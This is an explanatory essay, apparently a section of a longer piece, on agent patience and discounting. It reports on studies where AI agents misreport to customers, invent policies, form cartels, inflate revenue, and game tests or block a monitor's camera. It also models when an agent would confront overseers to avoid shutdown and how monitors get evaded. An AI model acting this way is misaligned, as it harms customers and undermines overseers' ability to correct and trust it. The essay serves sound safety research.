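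In the broadest study, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. The models ran a vending machine for a simulated year, alone or in groups of four, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Agents told customers that defects were normal variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices.

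Soltes and Jung also charged the agents for every token they used, so thinking cost money. The reasoning logs show that the agents weighed refund requests carefully at first, but later dismissed most of them outright, often without reading them. The Gazette reports that this kind of conduct occurred in a range of models, but gives no rates for any of it.

### Does refusing a refund cost the agent anything?

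Soltes compares the agents' behaviour with human myopia. A refusal is short-sighted only if it costs the agent money later, as it did for the shop whose customer left for good. Suppose that refusing a 3-dollar refund reduces the machine's profit by 5 cents a day from then on. The refund is then worth paying until 60 days before the end of the year. If a refusal doesn't reduce later profit at all, no refund is worth paying, however patient the agent is.

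In the original simulator, as Backlund and Petersson describe it, a language model sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price for each product. Every day, the simulator calculates sales from these numbers and adjusts the result for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. It then adds random variation and caps sales at the available stock. Nothing in the formula depends on how the agent treated earlier customers, so $\ell$ is zero. Andon Labs' description of Vending-Bench 2 likewise lists the weekday, season, weather and price as factors in sales. It doesn't mention reputation, though it doesn't say the list is complete.

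The agents that refused were therefore most likely following their score, which leaves out the customer's loss. Opus 5's remark about the missing penalty fits this explanation, since the model did consider what would happen later.

Because of the token fee, an agent that will refuse a refund anyway does better not to read the request at all. According to the web summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the benchmark charges 100 dollars per million output tokens, so 2,000 tokens of deliberation about a refund would cost 20 cents. Soltes and Jung may have charged a different rate. In a real shop, leaving complaints unread could be very expensive, because some reveal a faulty machine or a customer about to sue.

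However, models don't follow the score in every detail. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about 109 dollars in refunds per run, or 1.5 percent of its final balance, and apparently got nothing for it. Some models seem to have learned in training to pay refunds. The agents also couldn't see the sales formula, so the first time an agent refused a refund, it had to guess that refusing would cost nothing. In a more realistic shop, that guess would have been wrong.

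A more informative simulation would make $\ell$ greater than zero and let the agent discover it from falling sales. If the agent then paid refunds for most of the year and stopped in the last weeks, it would be doing what its score rewards. If it kept refusing all year, it would be scoring lower than it could, and a tester could look for poor foresight or impatience.

### When late costs do count

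*MerchantBench* (2026) simulates an online shop. It uses 98,843 real product records and gives the agent 26 tools for finding products, setting prices, following orders and managing cash. The agent finds out about supplier problems quickly, but the results of an order, including refunds, bad reviews and penalties, arrive late. To connect a bad review with the product decision that caused it, the agent has to trace individual orders and reconsider decisions it made weeks earlier.

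Eight models each worked with two sets of supporting software, in 48 year-long runs. The best combination of model and software ended with 27.3 percent of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting. Others checked less and less, failed to respond to late feedback, or saved a wrong assumption in their notes and increasingly relied on it.

Ignoring a late penalty here lowers the agent's own score, so its incentives don't justify doing so. But the 27.3 percent also reflects poor product choices, weak pricing and inactivity, and the overall result doesn't show how much of the gap the delays caused. Running the same shop with immediate reviews and penalties could test this. Delay would be the problem if the gap closed; otherwise, the agents would mainly be bad at running a shop.

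An agent can also miss late feedback for reasons unrelated to how it weighs the future. When a review arrives on day 140 about a product the agent listed on day 90, hundreds of messages have come in between, and the agent may no longer have the original decision in its working memory.

### Targets and threats

CoffeeBench, the coffee supply chain with six firms, shows how much changing agents' target can alter their conduct. When Sugiura and colleagues asked the agents only to maximise net income over 90 days, they observed no misconduct. Among models playing one of the two roasters, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with an average of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers an average of 15 percent below their asking price and paid about $4 per kilogram of green coffee, while other models paid $5 to $7. Much of its lead was therefore money that the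 farms would otherwise have earned.

The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of 20,000 dollars in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told each roaster in its prompt that the board would replace it if it missed the target, and that profit, costs and margins were irrelevant to its evaluation. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, proposed that each firm sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at 1,000 dollars a kilogram. Each firm would book 30,000 dollars of revenue, enough to beat the target, and neither would need to pay for 90 days.

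In other runs, the target was a net income of 8,000 dollars. The firms could inflate their income in a similar way unless the simulator revalued their stock at the end. The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which the two roasters traded at inflated prices.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net income, no revaluation | Net income, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
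| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and refused every time, on the grounds that the revenue would have no economic substance. The sham trades also damaged real business. In one run, the rival roaster turned down orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the coffee it had bought at 12,000 dollars a kilogram. That cost would have appeared in its accounts.

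A target for 30 days of revenue leaves out almost everything that would help a roaster in its second month, and the prompt was explicit about this. In this respect, the agents did what the score rewarded, as they did with the refunds. But the experiment changed the measure, the length of the run and the threat of replacement together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, removed the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost, which is legal but a poor way to run a firm that has to last beyond the month.

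*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) mainly varies the threat of failure. An agent reads about an event in the news, then picks a meme and an online community to post it in. It earns points that mimic upvotes. Harmful memes, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a person, often earn the most points, but moderators remove some of them, and the prompt warns the agent about this. In the high-pressure version, the agent must reach a financial target to stay in the market.

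All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The share of harmful choices rose from 39 to 61 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 30 to 44 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models predate the current leading ones, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

The change appeared in the first round and no model showed a significant trend after that, so the agents weren't responding to early losses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory of agents that can go bankrupt predicts that they gamble when they have little future left to lose and are more cautious when they have a lot, and they normally have the most in the first round. Gambling early can still make sense if the target is out of reach by safe means. But for six of the ten models, the return on investment was lower under pressure, and GPT-5.1's fell from 351 to 55 percent. These returns vary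 a lot between runs, so they only weakly suggest that the agents misjudged what would keep them in the market.

A wish to survive doesn't fully explain the agents' choices either. When three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes even more often, by 9 points on average, though they also openly mentioned the harm more often. Removals didn't deter the agents much, and they kept choosing harmful memes at elevated rates in later rounds.

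### A lake that several agents share

An agent that runs a vending machine badly mostly hurts its own owner's score, but an agent that takes too much of a limited shared resource also leaves less for the others. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation of this problem. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

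The agents can catch 10 tons each every month without reducing the stock, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, and from then on each agent can sustainably catch only 8 tons a month. The greedy agent gains 10 tons in the first month but loses 2 in every later month, so its advantage is gone after five more months. The other four agents also lose 2 tons a month each, without the initial gain.

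An agent that counts only the first few months should therefore take the 20 tons, while one that counts the whole year shouldn't, even if it cares only about its own catch. With more agents on the lake, each would bear less of the loss, so a selfish agent would have to look further ahead before it benefited from restraint.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. All but the strongest exhausted the resource, and even the best survived the full year in less than 54 percent of runs. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk to one another, and better when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as it planned to take. This suggests that many agents failed to work out the later effects of their catch, rather than disregarding them. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the survival rates are of historical interest.

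However, better reasoning may not be enough. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by some of the same researchers, models played a related game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Some models trained to reason at length contributed less than ordinary models did. A model that reasons well may more easily work out that it can profit from other players' contributions. The fund can't collapse the way a lake's fish stock can, so this result is more about selfish play than about patience.

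### Code that has to survive later changes

For programmers, a lasting result is code that other people can still change a year later. Suppose an agent adds a refund page to the shop's website. It can copy an existing page and edit it in an hour, or spend two hours reorganising the code so that both pages share the same parts. If each later change takes 15 minutes longer with the copied page, the shortcut has taken more time in total after the fifth change. The two versions get the same score on a test that runs once, when the agent finishes, and any reward for speed favours the copy.

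Some benchmarks from 2026 keep testing after that point. *SWE-CI* starts from an old version of a real software project and has agents develop it towards a later one over many rounds. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days of the projects' history. The score weights the result $a_i$ of each round $i$ with a factor $\gamma$ of at least 1:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^{i}\,a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^{i}}$$

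This reverses the usual discount. With a $\gamma$ of 1.1, the tenth round counts about 2.4 times as much as the first, so an agent that makes quick progress and then gets stuck in its own code scores worse than one that starts slowly and keeps going. The choice of $\gamma$ is as arbitrary here as in a discount, and it can change which agent ranks higher.

In *SlopCodeBench*, agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change, without knowing what will come next. In the first results, from early 2026, no model solved any problem from start to finish. In most runs, the code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version, but the code still deteriorated as the agent extended it.

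As with the vending machine, a messy program can have more than one explanation. An agent has an incentive to keep its code tidy only if it expects to build on that code later. In *SlopCodeBench*, the code got worse even though untidiness could hurt the agent's later results, which suggests a lack of skill or foresight. But the agents may have learned their habits in training, where a task usually ends as soon as the tests pass.

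## Does patience make an agent safer or more dangerous?

An agent that expects to deal with people again has a reason to keep its promises, just as one that will reuse its own code has a reason to keep it tidy. Suppose a supplier delivers heaters to the shop every month and sends the bill afterwards. If the shop's agent pays, the shop earns 10 dollars a month from the arrangement. If the agent keeps the heaters without paying, the shop earns 18 dollars this month, but from then on the supplier demands cash in advance and the shop earns only 5 dollars a month. Paying is at least as good as cheating when

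$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma} \ge 18 + \frac{5\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \gamma \ge \frac{8}{13} \approx 0.62.$$

With a gamma of 0.5, paying every month is worth 20 dollars and cheating is worth 23. With a gamma of 0.9, paying is worth 100 dollars and cheating only 63. A patient agent therefore pays its bills even if it doesn't care about the supplier.

Even a patient agent may have reason to cheat. If the supplier takes two months to notice that the money is missing, the agent earns the 18 dollars twice and the threshold rises to 0.78. If the agent can order under a new name after cheating, it has nothing to lose. A known end date can also remove the agent's reason to pay. The agent gains nothing by paying in the last month, so the supplier won't deliver on credit that month. Paying in the month before then protects no future credit, and the same reasoning applies to every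 earlier month.

### The same sum for a cartel

Suppose two shops sell the same heater. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 dollars a round. A shop that undercuts the other earns 18 dollars once, and then a price war leaves both with 5 dollars a round. These are the same numbers as before, so the high price holds when gamma is at least 8/13. It is sustained by the threat of what economists call a *trigger strategy*, in which each shop charges the high price until somebody undercuts and then competes forever. Raising gamma makes the agent more reliable towards its supplier, but also towards its fellow cartel member, which keeps prices high for customers.

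Shorter punishments require more patience. If the price war lasts two rounds, the threshold rises to 0.86. If it lasts one round, no gamma below 1 is enough, because the undercutting shop gains 8 dollars and loses at most 5. A one-round punishment would work only if profit in that round fell below 2 dollars. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a pricing algorithm that learned to punish for one round, in a market where one bad round was enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Unlike a permanent price war, this punishment lets both firms return to the high price.

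### What did the pricing algorithms learn?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether algorithms would discover collusion on their own. In the main experiment, two Q-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each saw the prices from the previous round and received its firm's profit as a reward, with a gamma of 0.95. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

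After hundreds of thousands of rounds, prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut for a single round, its rival also cut its price, and both then gradually returned to the high price. With three or four firms, collusion was weaker but still substantial.

Calvano and colleagues later reaffirmed in *Algorithmic Collusion* that these algorithms learn genuine collusion. Part of their case is that the outcome depends on the discount factor. The theory predicts less collusion when the discount factor is lower, because the threat of a price war does not deter a firm that ignores the future.

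Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that the threat of punishment keeps these prices high. They trained 1,024 pairs of similar algorithms, switched off learning and examined the resulting strategies. Prices averaged about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In 92 percent of pairs, an algorithm lost money if it undercut its rival for one round and then returned to its usual strategy, which fits the punishment explanation.

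Their other tests fit that explanation less well. When the researchers forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 94 percent of pairs, much as it did after an undercut. When they programmed an opponent to charge a high price until it was undercut and then compete forever, 77 percent of the trained algorithms undercut it within four rounds. Most tellingly, the best possible plan against the partner's fixed strategy earned 17.5 percent more on average than the algorithm's own strategy. A perfect optimiser with the same gamma would have switched to that plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the algorithms stopped experimenting before they found it.

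The training differed somewhat from the original, but in five pairs that followed the original procedure more closely, the best plan still earned 10.4 percent more. The audit also used only one value of gamma, so it doesn't show how much patience contributed to the high prices while the algorithms were still learning.

### High prices without patience

Algorithms with no patience can also keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which algorithms chose how much to produce. Those that counted only the current round and had no memory of past ones restricted output even more than the others. The threat of punishment couldn't have influenced these algorithms. They had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

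*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) finds both routes in simulated financial markets where the agents had private information about an asset. A trader who acts aggressively on such information moves the price, which reveals part of the information to others, so all the informed traders earn more if they all trade less aggressively.

On one route, the agents learned to trade cautiously until a large price swing triggered aggressive trading by all of them. This resembles the heater cartel, except that the trigger is a price swing rather than a visible undercut. According to Dou and colleagues, this behavior arises when there is little random trading and many investors don't react to information. More random trading would make it harder to tell whether a swing was caused by cheating or chance.

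The other route is a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose an aggressive trade gains 3 dollars or loses 1 with equal probability, while a cautious trade always earns 50 cents. The aggressive trade earns more on average, but an agent that gives up on it after two initial losses has a one in four chance of never learning this. If all the agents make this mistake, they stop competing hard and all of them profit. Dou and colleagues called the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity" in an earlier version of the paper. Both lead to the same restrained trading, which benefits the agents in the long run, as Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*.

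Lowering gamma should break a cartel that depends on future profit, but it won't necessarily help an agent that has wrongly given up on competing. That agent needs to experiment more. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning agents that experimented enough showed no collusion in one study. A tester could change gamma and the amount of experimentation separately to distinguish the two cases, but neither test would be conclusive. Gamma also affects how quickly an algorithm learns, and random price cuts can disrupt a real cartel as well as correct a mistake.

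Whether the second route counts as "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and here there is no agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last forever without any punishment, and notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful. Customers pay the high price with or without an agreement, so their concern differs from the legal scholar's. Language-model agents that fix prices by e-mail, as in the vending-machine simulations, come much closer to an ordinary agreement, even if some of them break it.

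These experiments are better evidence of what pricing algorithms can do than of what they do in practice, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

### Keeping options open

A patient agent may also value continuing to run, because it can't collect later rewards once somebody switches it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave this argument a mathematical form. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions.

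Suppose an agent can go left, where its operators switch it off for good, or right, into a waiting room that leads to three permanent jobs. The designer assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step to the "off" state and the three jobs, in some order. With a gamma of 1, meaning that the agent maximises its average reward, it ignores the short stay in the waiting room and goes to the state that gives 4 points. That state is "off" in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 999 jobs instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9 percent of the orders.

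With a gamma of 0, the agent ignores the three jobs because they lie beyond its next step, and compares only the rewards for "off" and the waiting room. If the designer assigns those two rewards at random as well, each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent has no general tendency to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues mean roughly this by "most reward functions" in their theorems. They take any reward function, rearrange which states get which rewards, and count how many arrangements favour each choice. Their general result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward. They also prove a result about keeping options open that holds for every gamma, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. They conjecture that when gamma is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

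The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. They also count every arrangement of rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They warn that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. For instance, a designer could give the "off" state 4 points, but then the agent would have a reason to get itself switched off.

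### When would an agent confront its overseers?

In the example with three jobs, the agent avoids shutdown just by turning right, but disabling an off switch would normally take effort and involve risk. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models when disabling the switch would be worthwhile for an agent whose reward doesn't penalise overriding people.

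The agent earns 1 point per step while it runs. Its overseers, the people who can switch it off, do so with probability $p$ at each step, and after that it earns nothing. It can instead confront them immediately, which costs $C$ points and the reward for that step but guarantees that nobody can ever switch it off. Confronting them is better when

$$-C + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

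The left side is the value of uninterrupted reward from the next step on, minus the cost of confronting the overseers. The right side is the value of cooperating, where the risk of shutdown further discounts future reward. With a gamma of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, uninterrupted reward is worth 99 points and cooperation is worth 50.25. The agent therefore gains by confronting its overseers if the cost is below 48.75 points.

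| Gamma, with a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost at which confrontation pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none, even if it is free |
| 0.95 | 2.2 points |
| 0.99 | 48.75 points |
| 0.999 | 908 points |

The result in this model depends heavily on both the agent's patience and the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, and the agent otherwise gives up only that step's reward by trying, an agent with a gamma of 0.99 needs at least a 51 percent chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile. With a gamma of 0.999, a 10 percent chance is enough. The overseers will probably switch off the more patient agent long before it has collected most of the reward it cares about, so it loses little by risking an attempt.

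Saklakov also assumes that the probability of shutdown, $p$, doesn't depend on what the agent does. If overseers never switched off an agent that behaved well, $p$ would be 0 for a cooperative agent, and cooperation would beat confrontation by at least 1 point at any gamma. With a gamma of 0.99, for example, cooperation would be worth 100 points and confrontation at most 99. Patience would then support good behaviour, as it did with the supplier. But a shop's owners also want to be able to replace a well-behaved agent with a better one, or stop it because the shop is closing. And if overseers punish only the misconduct they notice, a patient agent has a reason to hide its misconduct.

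Saklakov argues that if an agent would gain from confrontation and both sides know it, people should shut the agent down first, so peaceful coexistence isn't stable. In his model, an aligned agent avoids this because it places an enormous penalty on overriding people. The model describes the agent a designer would want, but not how to train it. He also overstates Turner and colleagues' result by applying it to "almost all" reward functions. They prove it for most, a distinction that *The Veto Variable* (2026) also stresses.

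### Should developers build patient planners?

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) argue in the *Science* policy article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They expect such agents to have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and think tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive. They also call for strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents and, according to an abstract of the article, mandatory reporting.

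Patience could make tests less informative. Suppose an agent can gain 1 point by misbehaving during a test, but its testers will then switch it off. If it behaves well, it can gain 100 points by misbehaving 50 steps later, when nobody is checking. With a gamma of 0.9, the later gain is worth about half a point, so the agent misbehaves during the test and is caught. With a gamma of 0.99, the later gain is worth 61 points, so the agent behaves well and passes. An agent can only make this choice if it can recognise the test and predict what follows, which is why the proposal targets capable agents.

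Regulators would have to decide what counts as long-term planning, which is hard because a language model has no discount factor to look up and they can't infer its patience from its skill at planning. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than an agent's goals, but a long sequence of harmless bookkeeping could look riskier than a short one that ends in a large payment.

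*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short planning horizon as one of several safeguards. Developers could also limit an agent's knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, or have another AI check them. The paper's main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could help researchers choose experiments. It could also estimate the harm from another agent's planned action and block that action if the risk is too high.

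Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when the possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown. They don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. The two papers share authors, so they aren't independent endorsements of restricting long-term planning.

### Do trained models behave like optimal agents?

The case for these restrictions is weaker if trained models don't try to maximise reward. Reward determines which behaviour becomes more likely during training, but the trained model may not have reward as its goal. A shop agent rewarded for answering politely may have learned to be polite rather than to seek reward. In that case, it wouldn't disable its off switch to earn more reward.

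Turner has made this objection to his own work. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also examines how much evidence such theorems provide about whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

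The concern partly remains even without the assumption that agents are optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) accept that trained agents may be far from optimal, and look instead at whether a way of making decisions is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can direct it towards many different outcomes. In the example with three jobs, suppose that for every setting that sends an agent to "off", three similar settings send it to a job instead. Most settings then lead it away from shutdown, even if it chooses its job badly. According to *The Veto Variable*, Krakovna and Kramar also argue that an agent whose learned goal merely fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Researchers have yet to establish whether today's leading models treat shutdown as undesirable.

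Restricting patience also has drawbacks. Saklakov's agent with a gamma of 0.5 doesn't confront anyone, even when its chance of shutdown is 50 percent per step, but he concedes that it may be ineffective at long tasks. With daily steps, such an agent would refuse any refund above 1 dollar to keep a customer who brings in 1 dollar a day, and it would cheat the heater supplier. Bengio and colleagues likewise accept that many human tasks require agency, and a system that only answers questions can't run the shop.

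A shop could keep the long horizon and limit the agent's authority instead. For example, the agent could plan a year of purchases while a person approves every payment above 500 dollars. This reduces the harm a bad plan could do, but the person needs to understand what each payment is for. A patient agent could also avoid review by splitting a large payment into several below 500 dollars.

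## Can short-sighted training produce lasting results?

Splitting a payment of 1,200 dollars into three of 400 is a plan with several steps, and the first payment gains the agent little unless the other two follow. Training can teach an agent such a plan if it credits early actions with later rewards. *Myopic optimisation* removes this credit by training each action only on the reward for that action, which is the same as setting gamma to 0. Without other changes, though, this would give the shop an agent that refuses every refund.

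Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to combine short-sighted training with far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add an overseer's forecast to the reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each situation $s$, training pushes the agent towards the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the later results, and training never adds them to the reward.

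In the refund example, refusing scores 0 and paying scores −20 plus the value the overseer places on keeping the customer, so the agent pays if that value is above 20 dollars. If each customer has a 1 percent chance per day of moving away and the overseer knows this, she values the customer at 99 dollars and paying scores 79. If she thinks he is worth only 15 dollars, the agent learns to refuse, however much he would really have brought in, because its decision accounts for the future only through her estimate.

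### No credit for later steps

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an unwanted strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps are necessary but not sufficient alone. They prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it can gain by influencing the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, but not any later situation or reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can gain by influencing anything up to the end of the episode.

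The theorem holds because the quantity that training maximises for this action doesn't include later rewards, so nothing the action changes later can raise it. For the same reason, a MONA agent gains nothing by disabling its off switch to collect future rewards, unless the overseer approves of disabling it. But the theorem describes the training objective, and a trained model may have learned other goals. The agent also still has a reason to make its action look good to the overseer.

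MONA keeps an agent from getting stuck like the repair agent that examined the same heater forever. An overseer with perfect foresight would rate finishing the job about 99 points above waiting for work, and examining the heater again about 97 points above waiting. An agent that adds up these approvals over many steps would keep examining, because it could collect the 97 points repeatedly. A MONA agent compares only the two ratings, so it finishes the job.

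In theory, good approval is enough for good long-term results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of what follows under that policy. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would handle the rest of the task, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

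In the main coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores for both training methods. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the program's score.

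After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating heavily. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list but lost 0.016 points for using 8 more characters. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and repeated each method ten times. Ordinary training earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that they hadn't written.

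The researchers had to arrange the task carefully to see this. The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so they told it in its prompt that it was a bad programmer. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce cheating, but not how often it would in normal training.

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes in.

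In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the cheating rates from data released by DeepMind. He then replaced the original overseer, which had access to the correct method for the task, with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
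| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that MONA is safe with a realistic overseer because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything will also fail to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training could produce a useful agent or bring the cheating back. Heath's study seems to be the only published reproduction attempt, and he did not repeat DeepMind's full neural-network training.

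In one version of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated. The agent unlearned the cheating, so MONA can remove this behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

An auction experiment was inconclusive. Two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices, like a cartel. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them this and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways to coordinate but ended up bidding against each other, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

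### Bad forecasts and real outcomes

Overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox. The myopic agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approval was more accurate. Even with large errors, they could find a training horizon at which the agent did well without cheating, but it had to be longer than a single step, and longer horizons also make cheating more likely. A developer with a poor overseer may therefore have to accept some of the risk that MONA is meant to remove.

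Agents with longer horizons don't always score higher, either. Farquhar and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best route and gets 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses a route that seems better at first and ends with −91.

Basing approval on outcomes caused a more serious failure. In a loan application task, MONA prevented a hack that ordinary training produced. The hack returned when a fixed model finished each case and the result served as the approval, because the agent had learned to influence what the fixed model did. In the shop, an agent could learn to write case notes that lead another model to close complaints in a profitable but unwanted way.

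MONA conflicts with Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation, which bases approval on a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues think that future superhuman systems would be safer if approval came from foresight and developers dealt with flattery in other ways. The choice depends on which failure is more likely. A shop has more to fear from false assurances if its agent answers single questions, and from hidden plans if the agent makes hundreds of linked payments.

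Forecasts are hard to separate from outcomes. In *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (2025), Farquhar, Lindner and Shah list a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, as an acceptable source of approval. Their later post, *MONA Three Month Later*, warns that a highly accurate market would bring the problem back. If traders foresaw that the agent's trick would work, they would bet on it, and the agent would get credit for it. The shop faces the same problem with its 99-dollar estimate. It could take the figure from old sales records, but if it kept updating the figure with the agent's own results, it would gradually return to ordinary reinforcement learning.

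### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The method also doesn't prevent a chatbot from flattering a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, but acknowledge that this argument is pragmatic.

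The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. In the discussion under *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a coauthor suggests that a step for a computer-using agent could contain perhaps 100 clicks, and that the overseer should see its immediate result. All three 400-dollar payments could fit into a step of that size. If each payment is its own step, the overseer has more to rate. Spending a minute rating each of a shop agent's 1,000 daily actions would take almost 17 hours. Developers would probably have to use a learned overseer, the setup in which Heath's results were weakest.

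The agent also misses good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given that move little approval. MONA agents can still surpass people by working faster, or by finding new strategies and explaining why they would work. But when the reward measures what people want, as winning does in Go, giving up the strategies an agent can't explain makes it less capable with no benefit in return.

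For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They expect MONA to become useful when agents can evade monitors, because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to hide its misbehavior. For example, an agent that earns money by sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code unless the overseer saw a benefit in it.

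### Short-sighted training, far-sighted model

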